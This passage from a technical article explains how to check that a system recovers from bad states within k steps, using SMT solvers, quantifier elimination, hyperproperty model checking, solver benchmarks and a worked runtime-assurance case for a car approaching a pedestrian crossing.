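| Every state with x ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 20 | none | every reachable bad state | as above |

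Adding states to the outer part of the formula can raise the k that the system needs but never lower it. Özkan and Würdemann use this to bound k_min when they can't compute the reachable states exactly. Exploring a limited number of steps gives a lower bound, and using a set that contains all the reachable states gives an upper bound. For the robot, nine steps of unrolling and the looser invariant place k_min between 9 and 20. Ten steps and the tighter invariant both give 10, so k_min is 10. In the class of systems they study, the lower bound eventually reaches k_min as the search gets deeper, but it can stop rising before then, so a pause alone doesn't show that it has reached k_min.

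### Search depth and recovery bound err in opposite directions

With k = 8, the check fails once the search includes x = 9. If n = 8, the check passes even though the robot is not 8-step recoverable, because x = 9 is nine steps out and the search stops at eight.

Suppose a programmer writes the rule for outward moves as b ≥ x instead of b ≥ x + 2. This makes no difference for the first ten steps. But at x = 10 with b = 10, the faulty rule lets the robot go one metre further, to x = 11 with b = 9. It can then drive back only nine metres before the battery is empty, so it stops permanently two metres from the dock.

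| Search depth n | Smallest k that passes, correct robot | Smallest k that passes, faulty robot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 10 | none |
| 19 | 10 | none |

If k is too small, the check rejects systems that recover slowly, such as the correct robot at k = 8. Setting n too small is the dangerous mistake, because the check then accepts systems that do not recover, such as the faulty robot at n = 10. Raising n makes the check harder to pass, but raising k makes it easier, so a larger k does not prevent this mistake. At n = 10, the faulty robot passes with k = 10 and would also pass with k = 1,000.

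Using the same value for n and k is a particularly bad idea. The correct robot then passes whatever the value is, because it can always return to the dock by retracing its steps, which takes no more than n steps. A check with n = k is uninformative for any system whose steps can be undone one at a time, because such a system always passes.

If the outer part covers all reachable states and every state outside S counts as bad, passing at any k implies that the system is recoverable without a time limit. For the robot, the tighter invariant covers all reachable states in a single query. Unrolling to n = 19 also covers them, since the last of the 56 reachable states, x = 1 with b = 1, takes 19 steps to reach, but showing that 19 is enough requires a separate argument. Even with full coverage, the result applies only to the model, which assumes that the dock always restores the battery to 20.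 That assumption fails if the battery wears out.

### Removing the inner quantifier

As with the pump, fixing the recovery controller C simplifies the formula. Suppose that C always drives the robot towards the dock. Each state then has only one continuation, and the query loses its "for all":

Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) ∧ Bad(sᵢ) ∧ t₁ = C(sᵢ) ∧ … ∧ tₖ = C(tₖ₋₁) ∧ ¬S(t₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬S(tₖ)

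Driving straight home is the shortest way back, so for this controller the smallest k that passes is again 10.

The simplification depends on C giving a next state everywhere. From x = 11 with b = 9, the faulty robot makes nine moves and then its battery is empty. If the model has no step for an empty battery, the run needed to satisfy the query for k = 10 doesn't exist. The query is therefore unsatisfiable, and the stranded robot passes at every search depth. The quantified version counts a dead end as a failure because it offers no path into S. Defining C so that a robot with an empty battery stays where it is fixes the problem, since the run then continues outside S for as long as the query requires.

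Tools for properties of the form "for every run there exists another run" use a similar device, a strategy that picks each step of the second run from what the first has done so far. According to *OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026), the user can supply the strategy, or a program can synthesise one by solving a game. Some tools require the user to supply it, and *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (Macedo and Pacheco, 2025) lists the need for such input among the obstacles to wider use. An engineer who already has a recovery controller can supply it as the strategy without extra work.

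Writing out every sequence of choices removes the quantifier even without a controller. The robot has at most two moves in each state, so k = 10 gives up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, and systems with more choices soon have too many to write out. In *From Quantified CTL to QBF*, Hossain and Laroussinie (2019) tried this kind of unfolding for CTL's path operators, with no limit on path length, and the resulting formula can grow with the factorial of the number of states. They also describe an alternative that avoids listing the paths by using a condition on each state and its immediate successors to characterise the states that can reach the goal.

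### Runs that the search cuts short

The encoding above gives every recovery its full k steps, however late it begins. Many tools, including pyfcstm, instead unroll whole runs to a single bound N, which cuts off a recovery that begins near the end. In an example from pyfcstm's documentation, a response is due within two steps, but the search bound is one step. No violation fits within the bound, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", but the tool reports "incomplete" because a response could still be pending when the search ends.

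Hsu, Sánchez and Bonakdarpour developed a general treatment of hyperproperties, which are properties that relate several runs of a system. Their formulas begin with quantifiers over whole runs, such as "for every run there exists a run such that …". Recovery fits this pattern if the model marks one bad moment on the first run. The system can then recover if, for every marked run, there exists a run that matches it up to the mark and reaches S within k further steps.

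Some requirements may still be pending when both runs stop at N, so the check needs a rule for evaluating them. The pessimistic reading assumes a pending requirement will never be met, while the optimistic reading assumes it will. Both readings apply to the formula in the solver, which is the negated claim, so the optimistic reading makes a failure easier to find.

Take the correct robot with k = 10 and N = 12, and a mark at step 8, where x = 8. By the cut-off, a companion that turned round at once has got back to x = 4 and still has six of its ten steps left. The negated claim says that every companion stays outside S for all ten. On the optimistic reading the six missing steps count in its favour, so the query is satisfiable, although the robot would in fact have got home. On the pessimistic reading they count against it, and the query is unsatisfiable. Neither answer settles the question.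 Hsu and colleagues prove which answers do:

| Reading of the negated claim | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | the claim is false for unbounded runs | inconclusive |
| Optimistic | inconclusive | the claim is true for unbounded runs |

Conclusive answers also remain valid for any larger N. With k = 8, for example, the pessimistic query becomes satisfiable at N = 17. By then the companions of a run marked at x = 9 have taken all eight steps without any reaching the dock, and increasing N can't change that. At N = 16 they have taken only seven steps, so the same query is unsatisfiable and the result is inconclusive.

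More unrolling cannot prove the correct claim, with k = 10. However large N is, some run has its mark just before the cut-off, so the optimistic query stays satisfiable. Hsu, Sánchez and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Loop Conditions for Bounded Model Checking Hyperproperties*, make the same point about claims that something always holds on infinite runs, which finite unrolling can refute but not prove.

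The exception is a system whose runs all end. Once every run has stopped in a state that repeats forever, nothing new can happen, so a variant of the two readings can give a definite verdict whether the property holds or fails. For example, a robot that makes a single trip and then shuts down at the dock finishes within 20 steps, so N = 20 is enough for a definite verdict.

The tool HyperQB grew out of this work. *HyperQB* (Hsu, Rabizadeh and colleagues, 2021) describes a version, revised in October 2025, that uses both SMT solvers and solvers for quantified Boolean formulas and can handle infinite-state programs. The restriction on verdicts remains, and Pacheco notes in November 2026 that HyperQB's unrolling is conclusive in both directions only for systems that terminate. For other systems it is conclusive in only one direction, and the reading determines which.

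For systems that run forever, the 2023 paper replaces unrolling with a simulation, a relation between the states of the first run's system and those of the companion's. Each initial state of the first system has a related initial state in the second. Related states agree on everything the property mentions, and whenever the first system takes a step, the second has a step that leads to related states again. The companion can therefore always match the first run, and the proof is a finite object, like an invariant. The method can miss true claims, because the companion's correct next step may depend on what the first run does later. Adding variables that predict the first run's future fixes some of these cases. Pacheco adds that the method has to list the states of the first system, which limits how large that system can be.

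Refuting recoverability with no time limit requires infinite runs, since a robot that hasn't come home yet may still do so. A solver can represent an infinite run as a lasso, but limiting the length of the lassos can produce false counterexamples. *HyperLasso* (Cunha, Pacheco and Macedo, 2026) gives an example with two systems, in which every run of the first needs a companion run in the second such that a condition *a* eventually holds in both at once. In the second system, *a* first becomes true in the third state. If the search allows only one-state lassos, the second system has none, so the solver finds no companion and reports a counterexample, even though a longer companion exists. Rejecting the robot at k = 8 was the same mistake, since the search allowed too few steps for the answering run.

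Their tool, HyperLasso, passes each suspected counterexample to an ordinary model checker that has no limit on the companion's length. If the checker finds no companion, the counterexample is real. If it finds one, HyperLasso raises the length limit for companions only and searches again. If HyperLasso finds no real counterexample, the result covers only first runs up to the chosen length.

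## Solving the formula: methods, cost and failure to answer

To answer a recovery query, a solver must find a bad state and show that no sequence of up to k steps leads from it to S. An SMT solver finds the state in its usual way, by trying values and backtracking when they conflict. Ruling out every recovery is harder, because a quantity such as a temperature has infinitely many possible values. Solvers either replace the quantified part with an equivalent quantifier-free formula or check a few well-chosen cases. The engineer can also remove the quantifier beforehand by specifying how the system should recover.

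### Eliminating a quantifier by hand

Suppose a tank is in S when it holds at most 2 cubic metres of water, and in one step a drain can remove any amount u from 0 to 3. A tank that holds x can recover in one step if

∃u [ 0 ≤ u ≤ 3 ∧ 0 ≤ x − u ≤ 2 ]

The lower limits on u are 0 and x − 2, and the upper limits are 3 and x. A suitable u exists exactly when no lower limit exceeds an upper limit, which gives 0 ≤ 3, 0 ≤ x, x − 2 ≤ 3 and x − 2 ≤ x. The first and last always hold, so the condition reduces to 0 ≤ x ≤ 5. Removing u in this way is called quantifier elimination. Repeating it with 5 in place of 2 gives x ≤ 8 for two steps, and k steps give x ≤ 2 + 3k. If a storm can fill the tank to 10, k_min is therefore 3.

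The method also handles "for all". Suppose d cubic metres of rain fall in each step after the controller has set the drain, where d is between 0 and 1. The water left is x − u + d, which must be at most 2 even when d = 1, so x − u can be at most 1. Eliminating u then gives x ≤ 4. Each step now lowers the level by only 2 in the worst case, and k_min rises to 4.

The tank example is easy because it has few limits. Eliminating a variable with p lower limits and q upper limits produces p × q comparisons, so ten of each produce 100. If half of those are lower limits on the next variable and half are upper limits, eliminating it produces 2,500. Practical tools discard redundant conditions as they go, but a k-step recovery has at least k variables to eliminate.

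### Candidates and counterexamples

Model-based quantifier instantiation (MBQI) tries to solve the formula by checking only a few cases. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a loop. The solver picks a candidate for the "there exists" variables and looks for values of the "for all" variables that refute it. If it finds some, it adds a constraint that rules out the candidate, and often others too, then tries another. In a recovery query, the candidate is a bad state, and the values that refute it are a recovery that works from that state.

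Here is the query for a tank without rain that can hold at most 5, with k = 1:

```
x > 2                                          the tank is in a bad state
x ≤ 5                                          it holds no more than 5
∀u [ 0 ≤ u ≤ 3 → (x − u < 0 ∨ x − u > 2) ]     no setting of the drain works
```

| Round | Candidate | Counterexample | New constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 3 | u = 2, which leaves 1 | x < 2 or x > 4 |
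| 2 | x = 5 | u = 3, which leaves 2 | x < 3 or x > 5 |

Each new constraint is the third line with a number in place of u. After the second round, x would have to be both above 5 and at most 5, so the query is unsatisfiable and the tank passes. Two drain settings were enough to cover infinitely many levels. If the tank could hold 10, the same two constraints would still allow levels above 5. The solver might pick x = 6, find no u that works, and return "satisfiable".

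Heck and colleagues use the loop to look for one policy that works in every environment in a set, which resembles looking for a recovery controller that hasn't been designed yet. In their example, a beetle on a small grid has to reach a target from any of three starting cells. The first candidate policy fails from the bottom right corner, and the second works from all three. Actions in these models have random outcomes, so the tool passes each policy to a program that specialises in calculating probabilities. The tool solved 262 of 372 benchmarks, with 30 minutes for each, while Z3 solved 92 when given each problem as one large formula. Both approaches use Z3, so the gain comes largely from taking the numerical work out of the formula.

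The loop doesn't always end. Suppose the tank counts as recovered only when it is completely empty. For the candidate x = 3, the counterexample is u = 3, which rules out only that level. The next candidate might be 2.5, then 2.25, and a solver that substituted only numbers could continue forever. Substituting the expression u = x rules out every level at once, since x − x is always 0. Solvers therefore try expressions as well as numbers, but they have to guess which expressions to try. *Inductive Satisfiability Certification for Universal Quantifiers and Uninterpreted Function Symbols* (Ratschan, Nugraha and colleagues, 2026) points out that MBQI can still produce an endless series of cases for some formulas about arrays.

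### Supplying the recovery as a function

The expression u = x is a small recovery rule. For the original tank, the rule u = min(x, 3) empties the tank if it can and otherwise drains as much as possible. With this rule in place of u, the query has no quantifier left:

2 < x ≤ 5 ∧ ¬( 0 ≤ x − min(x, 3) ≤ 2 )

It is unsatisfiable, because the rule leaves 0 when x is at most 3 and x − 3 otherwise. Fixing a recovery controller has the same effect, but a rule written only for the proof doesn't have to be usable in practice. If the claim is only that a recovery exists, the rule could use quantities that no sensor measures.

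Synthesis tools can sometimes find the rule. They usually look for a function that gives a correct output for every input, and give up if some input has none. *Program Synthesis for Non-Linear Real Arithmetic* (Akshay, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example 0.9 < x² + y² < 1, where x is the input and y is the output. No y works for x = 2, so the usual tools produce nothing, even for the inputs that do have an answer. The paper's tool, NQSynth, produces a program that returns a suitable y or reports that there is none. This would suit a recovery check, where the inputs without an answer are the states that can't recover.

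A report of "none" is fully reliable only for some kinds of condition, including those with a single output. With several outputs, the program may report "none" even though an answer exists. A recovery of k steps needs at least k outputs unless the engineer treats the steps one at a time. Any outputs the program returns are correct.

### Which formulas a solver can always decide

Whether a solver is bound to reach an answer, given enough time and memory, depends on the theory that the formula uses.

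| Theory, with quantifiers | Decidable? | Example in a recovery model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic over the reals | yes | levels and temperatures that change at constant rates |
| Linear arithmetic over the integers | yes | the robot's position and charge |
| Bit-vectors of fixed length | yes | registers and compiled code |
| Polynomials over the reals | yes, at very high cost | braking distance, which grows with the square of speed |
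| Polynomials over the integers | no | products of counters |
| Linear integer arithmetic with unknown functions | no | a component whose behaviour nobody has specified |
| Real arithmetic with sine | no | the heading of a vehicle |

Formulas over bit-vectors are decidable because each variable has finitely many possible values, although a 64-bit variable already has about 18 billion billion. Quantifier elimination also works for polynomials over the reals, but *SMT and Functional Equation Solving over the Reals* (Brown, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2025) says it takes a great deal of computation, both in theory and in practice, and recommends exploiting each problem's structure. For example, two polynomials in x are equal for every real x exactly when their coefficients match, so a solver can compare coefficients instead of running the general algorithm.

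When a formula contains sines, exponentials or similar functions, some solvers decide it only up to a numerical tolerance δ. One is dReal, which Nguyen and colleagues include in their comparison of tools. An answer of "unsatisfiable" is exact, but "δ-satisfiable" means only that the formula has a solution when every inequality is relaxed by δ. The guarantee requires the variables to have bounded ranges.

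For the tank that holds at most 5, a failure would need a level above 5, so the exact query is unsatisfiable. With δ = 0.1, the solver may still accept a level of 5 as a failure, because full drainage leaves exactly 2 and the loosened formula treats anything above 1.9 as outside S. A pass from such a solver is therefore sound, but a reported failure may be a recovery that succeeds with almost no margin. Rerunning the query with a smaller δ can distinguish such a recovery from a real failure, unless the margin is exactly zero, as it is here. The engineer may want to know about a margin this narrow anyway.

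### Why each disruption makes the problem harder

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them can grow with the size of the input. The class NP contains problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, even if finding one is hard. Finding a plan when nothing will disrupt it is in NP, because a computer can check the plan by following it. This problem has the form "there exists a plan" and is on level 1 of the polynomial hierarchy. Level 2 contains problems of the form "there exists a choice such that for every reply …", and each further level adds one more alternation between "there exists" and "for every".

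For a finite system with all its steps written out, the basic recovery query is at level 2 because it is true when some run reaches a bad state from which every continuation fails. Fixing the controller lowers the query to level 1, which is the theoretical reason this simplification helps so much. If the controller is unknown and a disturbance can occur at every step, the level rises with k.

Ban Kirigin and colleagues prove that time-bounded resilience to n disruptions is complete for level 2n + 1, meaning that the problem belongs to that level and is at least as hard as every other problem on it. With one disruption, the problem has three quantifiers, for the plan, the disruption and the new plan, so it is at level 3. With two disruptions, it is at level 5.

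To show that the problem belongs there, they prove that a plan for a + b time units has at most (a + b + 1)m steps, where m is the number of facts that describe a state. Plans are therefore short enough for a computer to quickly check any given series of plans and disruptions. To show that the problem is as hard as any other on its level, they translate logical formulas with 2n + 1 alternating groups of quantifiers into planning problems. The system's moves set the "there exists" variables, and the disruptions set the "for all" variables. The system can always reach its goal exactly when the formula is true, so a fast method for checking resilience would also solve all such formulas quickly.

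The theorem assumes that only a limited number of actions fit into one time unit, that the facts have bounded size and that critical states are easy to recognise. It describes the worst case, so individual systems can still be easy. Most theorists expect each level to be harder than the one below, which would mean that no encoding can turn every two-disruption problem into a one-disruption problem of similar size.

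Ban Kirigin and colleagues tested this on their travel example with Maude, a language for describing systems with rewrite rules and exploring their possible behaviours. The traveller has to attend two or three events, and a disruption cancels, delays or diverts the next flight. The trip starts either on the last day that works if nothing goes wrong, or one day earlier.

| Trip | One disruption | Two disruptions | Three disruptions |
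|---|---|---|---|
| 2 events, last possible day | not resilient, 0.09 s | – | – |
| 2 events, a day earlier | resilient, 0.08 s | resilient, 0.15 s | not resilient, 7.5 s |
| 3 events, last possible day | not resilient, 1.4 s | – | – |
| 3 events, a day earlier | resilient, 0.3 s | resilient, 0.7 s | no verdict |

The dashes mark cases that were not tested because the trip had already failed with fewer disruptions. The program can declare a trip resilient once it finds one good plan, but it must reject every candidate plan before declaring the trip not resilient. This can take much longer when many plans almost work, as in the 7.5-second case. When the disruptions changed the events instead of the flights, checking the two-event trip with the earlier start took 0.1 seconds for one disruption and 35 seconds for two. The trip could not withstand two disruptions.

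Starting a day earlier makes the traveller more resilient but gives the program more states to search. In a simpler test with three events, which only counted the outcomes after two disruptions, the extra day raised the number of states from about 21,000 to 263,000. A system with large reserves can therefore be harder to check than one with hardly any.

### Measured cost

Quantifiers can also save memory. Nguyen and colleagues used them for plain safety checks on rectangular hybrid automata, which are machines with several modes in which every real-valued quantity changes at a rate between fixed limits. Their encoding writes the transition relation only once and states that, for every step number i, it connects state i to state i + 1. They ran this encoding in Z3 and compared it with HyComp and dReach (which uses dReal), two tools that unroll the relation by writing out every step. One test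 system was the Lynch-Shavit protocol, which stops two processes from using a shared resource at the same time.

| Check | Quantified, Z3 | HyComp | dReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-mode example, up to 128 steps | 5.4 s, 41 MB | 1.6 s, 129 MB | 19,896 s, 813 MB |
| Lynch-Shavit, 3 processes, up to 16 steps | 1,092 s, 145 MB | 193 s, 771 MB | no usable result |
| Lynch-Shavit, 4 processes, up to 8 steps | 1,062 s, 709 MB | over 4 GB | no usable result |

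The quantified encoding was slower than HyComp but used much less memory, so it could finish the largest case, which took almost 12 hours at 16 steps. The encoding does not explain the whole difference, because the tools use different solvers. The version of Z3 also predates 2016. These results are little evidence of how recovery queries would perform, because the quantifier in this encoding ranges only over step numbers, and seven bits are enough to number 128 steps, while the quantifier in a recovery query ranges over every possible sequence of k steps.

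A comparison from 2026 is less favourable to quantifiers. Huvar and Pastva (2026), in *SMT with Uninterpreted Functions and Monotonicity Constraints in Systems Biology*, look for unknown functions that describe how genes regulate one another. Biologists often know that one gene only promotes or only inhibits another, so raising an input must never lower the output, or never raise it. For promotion, the direct way to write this is "for all inputs x ≤ y, f(x) ≤ f(y)", but imposing the rule on the finitely many places where f appears in the formula is enough. Huvar and Pastva either added all these cases at the start (eager instantiation) or added a case only when a candidate solution violated it (lazy instantiation). All versions used Z3, with 10 minutes for each problem.

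| Benchmarks | Problems | Better quantified version | Lazy | Eager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean models | 8,381 | 8,242 | 8,381 | 8,381 |
| Integer models | 465 | 0 | 417 | 465 |
| Large gene network | 144 | 87 | 144 | 144 |

The quantified versions solved none of the integer problems, on which eager instantiation did best. Lazy instantiation was usually faster on the large gene network, where eager instantiation has to add many cases that may not be needed. The method relies on a theorem about functions of this kind, and recovery queries have no such theorem in general. A similar method is available when the system has finitely many actions. For the robot, the eager version writes out all 1,024 sequences of ten moves, while the lazy version adds a sequence only when the solver proposes a state from which it works.

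### What current solvers manage

SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers, again includes a single-query track in 2026. In the 2025 track, solvers had 20 minutes and 30 gigabytes of memory for each problem. Four of the categories with quantifiers involve bit-vectors. *BV (Single Query Track)* (2025) has bit-vectors alone, *UFBV (Single Query Track)* (2025) adds unknown functions, *AUFBV (Single Query Track)* (2025) also adds arrays, and *BVFPLRA (Single Query Track)* (2025) combines bit-vectors with floating-point numbers and linear real arithmetic. The table gives the results of cvc5, a general-purpose solver, and Bitwuzla, which specialises in bit-vectors, floating-point numbers and arrays.

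| Category | Problems | Solved by cvc5 | Solved by Bitwuzla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-vectors | 1,040 | 952 | 839 |
| Bit-vectors and functions | 144 | 96 | 96 |
| Bit-vectors, functions and arrays | 761 | 214 | 528 |
| Bit-vectors, floating point and linear reals | 266 | 252 | 257 |

Neither solver is best on every kind of problem, and when arrays are involved, one solves over 300 more problems than the other. Problems that combine unknown functions with polynomial arithmetic remain hard. In SMT-COMP's *Equality_NonLinearArith (Single Query Track)* (2025), the winner, cvc5, solved 6,722 of 10,232 problems and ran out of time on 3,136. The benchmarks come from many applications, so these rates don't predict whether a solver will answer a particular recovery query.

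Neither solver gave a wrong answer in these categories, but wrong answers do occur elsewhere. *Satisfiability Modulo Extensional Constant Arrays* (Preiner, Niemetz and Barrett, 2026) reports some from Z3 and another solver, MathSAT5, on formulas comparing arrays that start with the same value in every position, such as memory filled with zeros. Two writes can change every value in an array with two positions, but no finite number of writes can do this in an infinite array. Z3's method was designed for infinite arrays, and real memory is finite. Preiner and colleagues have added a method to Bitwuzla that handles both finite and infinite arrays. For a result that matters, running a second solver with a different method is an easy way to guard against wrong answers.

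### When the solver does not answer

When a formula contains quantifiers, a timeout can be a bad sign, even after hours without a counterexample. Ratschan and colleagues explain that solvers are mainly built to prove formulas unsatisfiable. To return "satisfiable", a solver usually has to construct a complete solution, and it may be unable to do so even for a formula as simple as f(0) = 0 ∧ ∀x f(x + 1) = f(x) + 1, whose solution assigns a different value to every integer.

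A recovery query is satisfiable when the system fails to recover, so in a theory with this weakness, a system that recovers may pass quickly while one that doesn't produces a timeout. On the large gene network in Huvar and Pastva's comparison, their better quantified version solved all 87 unsatisfiable problems in under 3 seconds each but none of the 57 satisfiable ones, so every timeout was on a satisfiable problem. The imbalance depends on the theory. In the floating-point category above, Bitwuzla solved 232 satisfiable problems and 25 unsatisfiable ones.

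Several changes to the query are worth trying before giving more time to the same one.

**Quantifying over actions instead of states can rule out more states at once.** The robot query in Python quantifies over positions and charges, so a recovery from x = 9 with 11 units of charge is a list of numbers that rules out only that state. If the formula quantifies over moves and calculates the positions from them, the sequence "ten moves inward" rules out every state the robot can reach.

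**Engineers can add likely recoveries by hand.** Brown and colleagues describe a problem about an unknown function that neither cvc5 nor the theorem prover Vampire could solve in 10 minutes. After they added six cases of the "for all" statement, both tools solved it within a second. In a recovery query, each case is a sequence of actions that the engineer expects to work. The engineer can also delete the "for all" and keep only these cases. If the result is unsatisfiable, at least one of the listed sequences works from each bad state in the query, and the check passes. If it is satisfiable, the solver has found a bad state from which none of them works, and a separate query can test whether another recovery does.

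One option is to use a smaller k, which shortens the formula and makes the claim stronger, since a pass with k = 6 is also a pass with k = 10. A smaller search depth n also shortens the formula, but it weakens the claim.

The engineer can replace a difficult expression with a linear one if the new formula includes every bad state of the original and allows no recovery that the original forbids. If the simplified system passes the check, the original would too, but a failure may be caused by the simplification.

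**Run several solvers at once.** Brown and colleagues ran up to eight solver configurations in parallel and stopped when the first one finished.

If the query still times out, the result is "undecided", and the record should give n, k, the solver and its version, and the time limit. Answers for shorter runs remain valid. For example, if the queries for runs of 0 to 7 steps are unsatisfiable and the query for 8 steps times out, the engineer has shown that the system is k-step recoverable up to n = 7, but doesn't know whether any bad states first appear at step 8.

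## A case in full: proving that a vehicle's safety controller recovers in time

A car keeps moving between sensor readings, so a check that looks only at the moments of those readings can miss a danger in between. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) addresses this problem in a complete recovery check. It models a car approaching a pedestrian crossing and a car following another on a highway, and uses Z3 to look for a recovery that fails.

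### Two controllers and a switch

Each car has an unverified primary controller, typically based on machine learning, and a simpler safe controller that engineers trust. A decision module assesses the risk at regular intervals, here every 0.1 seconds, and chooses which controller drives. This design is called a runtime assurance architecture and goes back to the Simplex architecture of the late 1990s. The safety argument depends on the safe controller and the decision module, so the primary controller can be arbitrarily complex.

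The decision module distinguishes four levels of risk. Their names are confusing, because the level Safe is where a recovery has to begin.

| Level | What happens | Role in the recovery claim |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | the primary controller drives | safe set S |
| Safe | the safe controller takes over | bad states |
| Unsafe | the safe controller keeps driving | the car may pass through during a recovery |
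| Bad | emergency systems step in | forbidden states |

For the pedestrian crossing, the level depends on the car's speed v and its distance from the crossing. The car can brake at up to 8 m/s², so its stopping distance in metres is dStop = v²/16. One version of the model uses these levels:

- Safer: distance ≥ dStop + 3v
- Safe: dStop + 2v ≤ distance < dStop + 3v
- Unsafe: dStop + v ≤ distance < dStop + 2v
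- Bad: distance < dStop + v

The numbers 3, 2 and 1 are time gaps in seconds. At 10 m/s the stopping distance is 6.25 metres, so the car is Safer at 36.25 metres or more, Safe down to 26.25 and Unsafe down to 16.25.

### What the claim demands

Nigam and Talcott call a system recoverable within t ticks if, whenever it is at Safe, it is at Safer t ticks later and never enters Bad, even between ticks. A tick is one sampling interval, and t is the recovery bound k.

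The claim must hold for every run under the safe controller, so showing that some use of the pedals would get the car back to Safer is not enough. The query needs no inner "for all" because the controller is fixed. It also needs no search depth n, because the search starts from every situation at level Safe within the model's ranges of speed, distance and acceleration, including some the car may never reach.

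The wording "t ticks later" is slightly too strict. Once the car is back at Safer, the primary controller takes over again, and the car may leave Safer before tick t. The proof of the paper's main theorem ends each recovery at the first tick when the car is Safer, so it supports the claim "within t ticks".

In each tick of the model, the car reads its sensors and chooses an acceleration a, and then everything moves for 0.1 seconds. Speeds and positions are symbols linked by equations such as v₁ = v₀ + 0.1a, so one symbolic run stands for infinitely many concrete ones. Maude lists the symbolic runs, and Z3 checks whether any values of the symbols make one of them fail. If none do, the claim holds for every situation in the model. The formulas contain squares of speeds, so they belong to the theory of polynomials over the reals, which takes a lot of computation to solve.

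### What can happen between two ticks

Suppose the car is 12.404 metres from the crossing at 8.2 m/s and is braking at 4 m/s², half its maximum.

| Time | Speed | Distance | Bad below | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8.2 m/s | 12.404 m | 12.4025 m | Unsafe |
| 0.05 s | 8.0 m/s | 11.999 m | 12.0000 m | Bad |
| 0.10 s | 7.8 m/s | 11.604 m | 11.6025 m | Unsafe |

The decision module reads Unsafe twice and misses the visit to Bad. A dip of a millimetre is harmless, but the depth grows with the square of the sampling interval. With one sample per second, a similar dip could be about a quarter of a metre deep.

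Nigam and Talcott define three conditions under which a sampling interval is adequate. The strictest, one-transition adequacy, allows at most one change of level between consecutive samples. If it holds, checking the samples for Bad is enough. They avoid it because its definition nests "for all" and "there exists" several times, which makes proofs very hard to automate. It also cannot be met for the levels given above, because a shorter interval makes the dip shallower but never removes it, so some situation always violates the condition.

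A weaker condition, which the paper calls ≺₁-adequacy, allows visits to a neighbouring level between samples. If two samples show different levels, the car must have been at one of those two levels throughout. If they show the same level, it may also have visited the level just above or below. The car in the table satisfies this condition, which doesn't rule out a visit to Bad between two Unsafe samples.

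The weakest condition, bad-adequacy, requires only that the car was never at Bad between two samples if neither of them was Unsafe or Bad. One-transition adequacy implies ≺₁-adequacy, which implies bad-adequacy.

Under either of the weaker conditions, it is enough to check that no sample during the recovery is Unsafe or Bad. This check is stricter than the claim, which lets the car pass through Unsafe, so a controller that lets the car briefly enter Unsafe may fail the check even though it meets the definition.

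### From one recovery to an endless drive

A car may need to recover thousands of times, and no solver can unroll a lifetime of driving. Nigam and Talcott prove that checking one recovery period is enough if the sampling interval meets any of the three adequacy conditions and the car cannot skip Safe. A car skips Safe if it is at Safer at one sample and at Unsafe or Bad at the next.

The proof divides a run into periods of normal driving and periods of recovery. During normal driving, every sample is at Safer, and adequacy ensures that the car does not enter Bad between samples. When the car leaves Safer, its next sample must be at Safe, because the car cannot skip that level, so the safe controller takes over in time. The one-period check guarantees that the car then returns to Safer within t ticks without entering Bad. Normal driving then resumes, so by induction the argument covers any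 number of recoveries.

The theorem also assumes that the run begins at Safe or better and that the car stays within the ranges the model covers. Otherwise, the next recovery may start from a situation that nobody checked. The decision module must also recognise when the car is at Safe. The theorem refers to the car's actual level, so a sensor that overestimates the distance could delay the switch, even if the safe controller can handle the same error once it is driving. Finally, the model assumes that sensing and deciding take no time.

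### The pedestrian crossing

Nigam and Talcott ran all their checks on a six-core machine with 16 GB of memory and stopped any check that took more than an hour.

| Pedestrian model | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safer as defined above | fails, 34 s | fails, 115 s |
| Safer redefined, gaps 3, 2, 1 | fails, 27 s | proved, 621 s |
| Safer redefined, gaps 5, 2, 1 | fails, 27 s | fails, 93 s |
| Gaps 3, 2, 1, sensor error up to 50% | – | fails, 103 s |
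| Gaps 3, 2, 1, sensor error up to 33% | – | fails, 104 s |
| Gaps 3, 2, 1, sensor error up to 12.5% | – | proved, 637 s |
| Gaps 3, 2, 1, sensor error up to 10% | – | proved, 734 s |

The dashes mark checks that were unnecessary because the car fails at k = 4 even with perfect sensors. The sensor error is a fraction of the distance between the car and the pedestrian.

In the counterexample to the original definition, the car is moving slowly about half a metre from the crossing. The bands between levels are v metres wide, so they are very narrow at low speed. At 0.2 m/s, Safe covers only the distances from about 0.4 to 0.6 metres. Nigam and Talcott concluded that the definition was at fault and changed it. The car now also counts as Safer if it is slower than a limit called lowSpd, set below walking pace, or further away than a limit called farAway. The other levels have to exclude these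 cases because the framework allows only one level at a time.

Enlarging the safe set makes any recovery check easier to pass, so the new definition needs its own justification. The larger set can also violate the no-skipping condition. Suppose lowSpd is 1 m/s and the car is moving at 0.9 m/s, half a metre from the crossing. The car is at Safer, so the primary controller is driving. If that controller accelerates at 2 m/s² for one tick, the car reaches 1.1 m/s with 0.4 metres left. At that speed, Bad begins about 1.18 metres from the crossing, so the car has gone straight from Safer to Bad.

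Nigam and Talcott report that their tool ruled out skipping in every scenario in about a second. That result makes sense if the check used the speed range in their appendix, which starts at 2 m/s, and lowSpd is at most 2 m/s. But the main text gives the range as 0 to 10 m/s, and a car that has just braked for a pedestrian may well be moving at less than 2 m/s. Anyone reusing the model should repeat the check with the full range.

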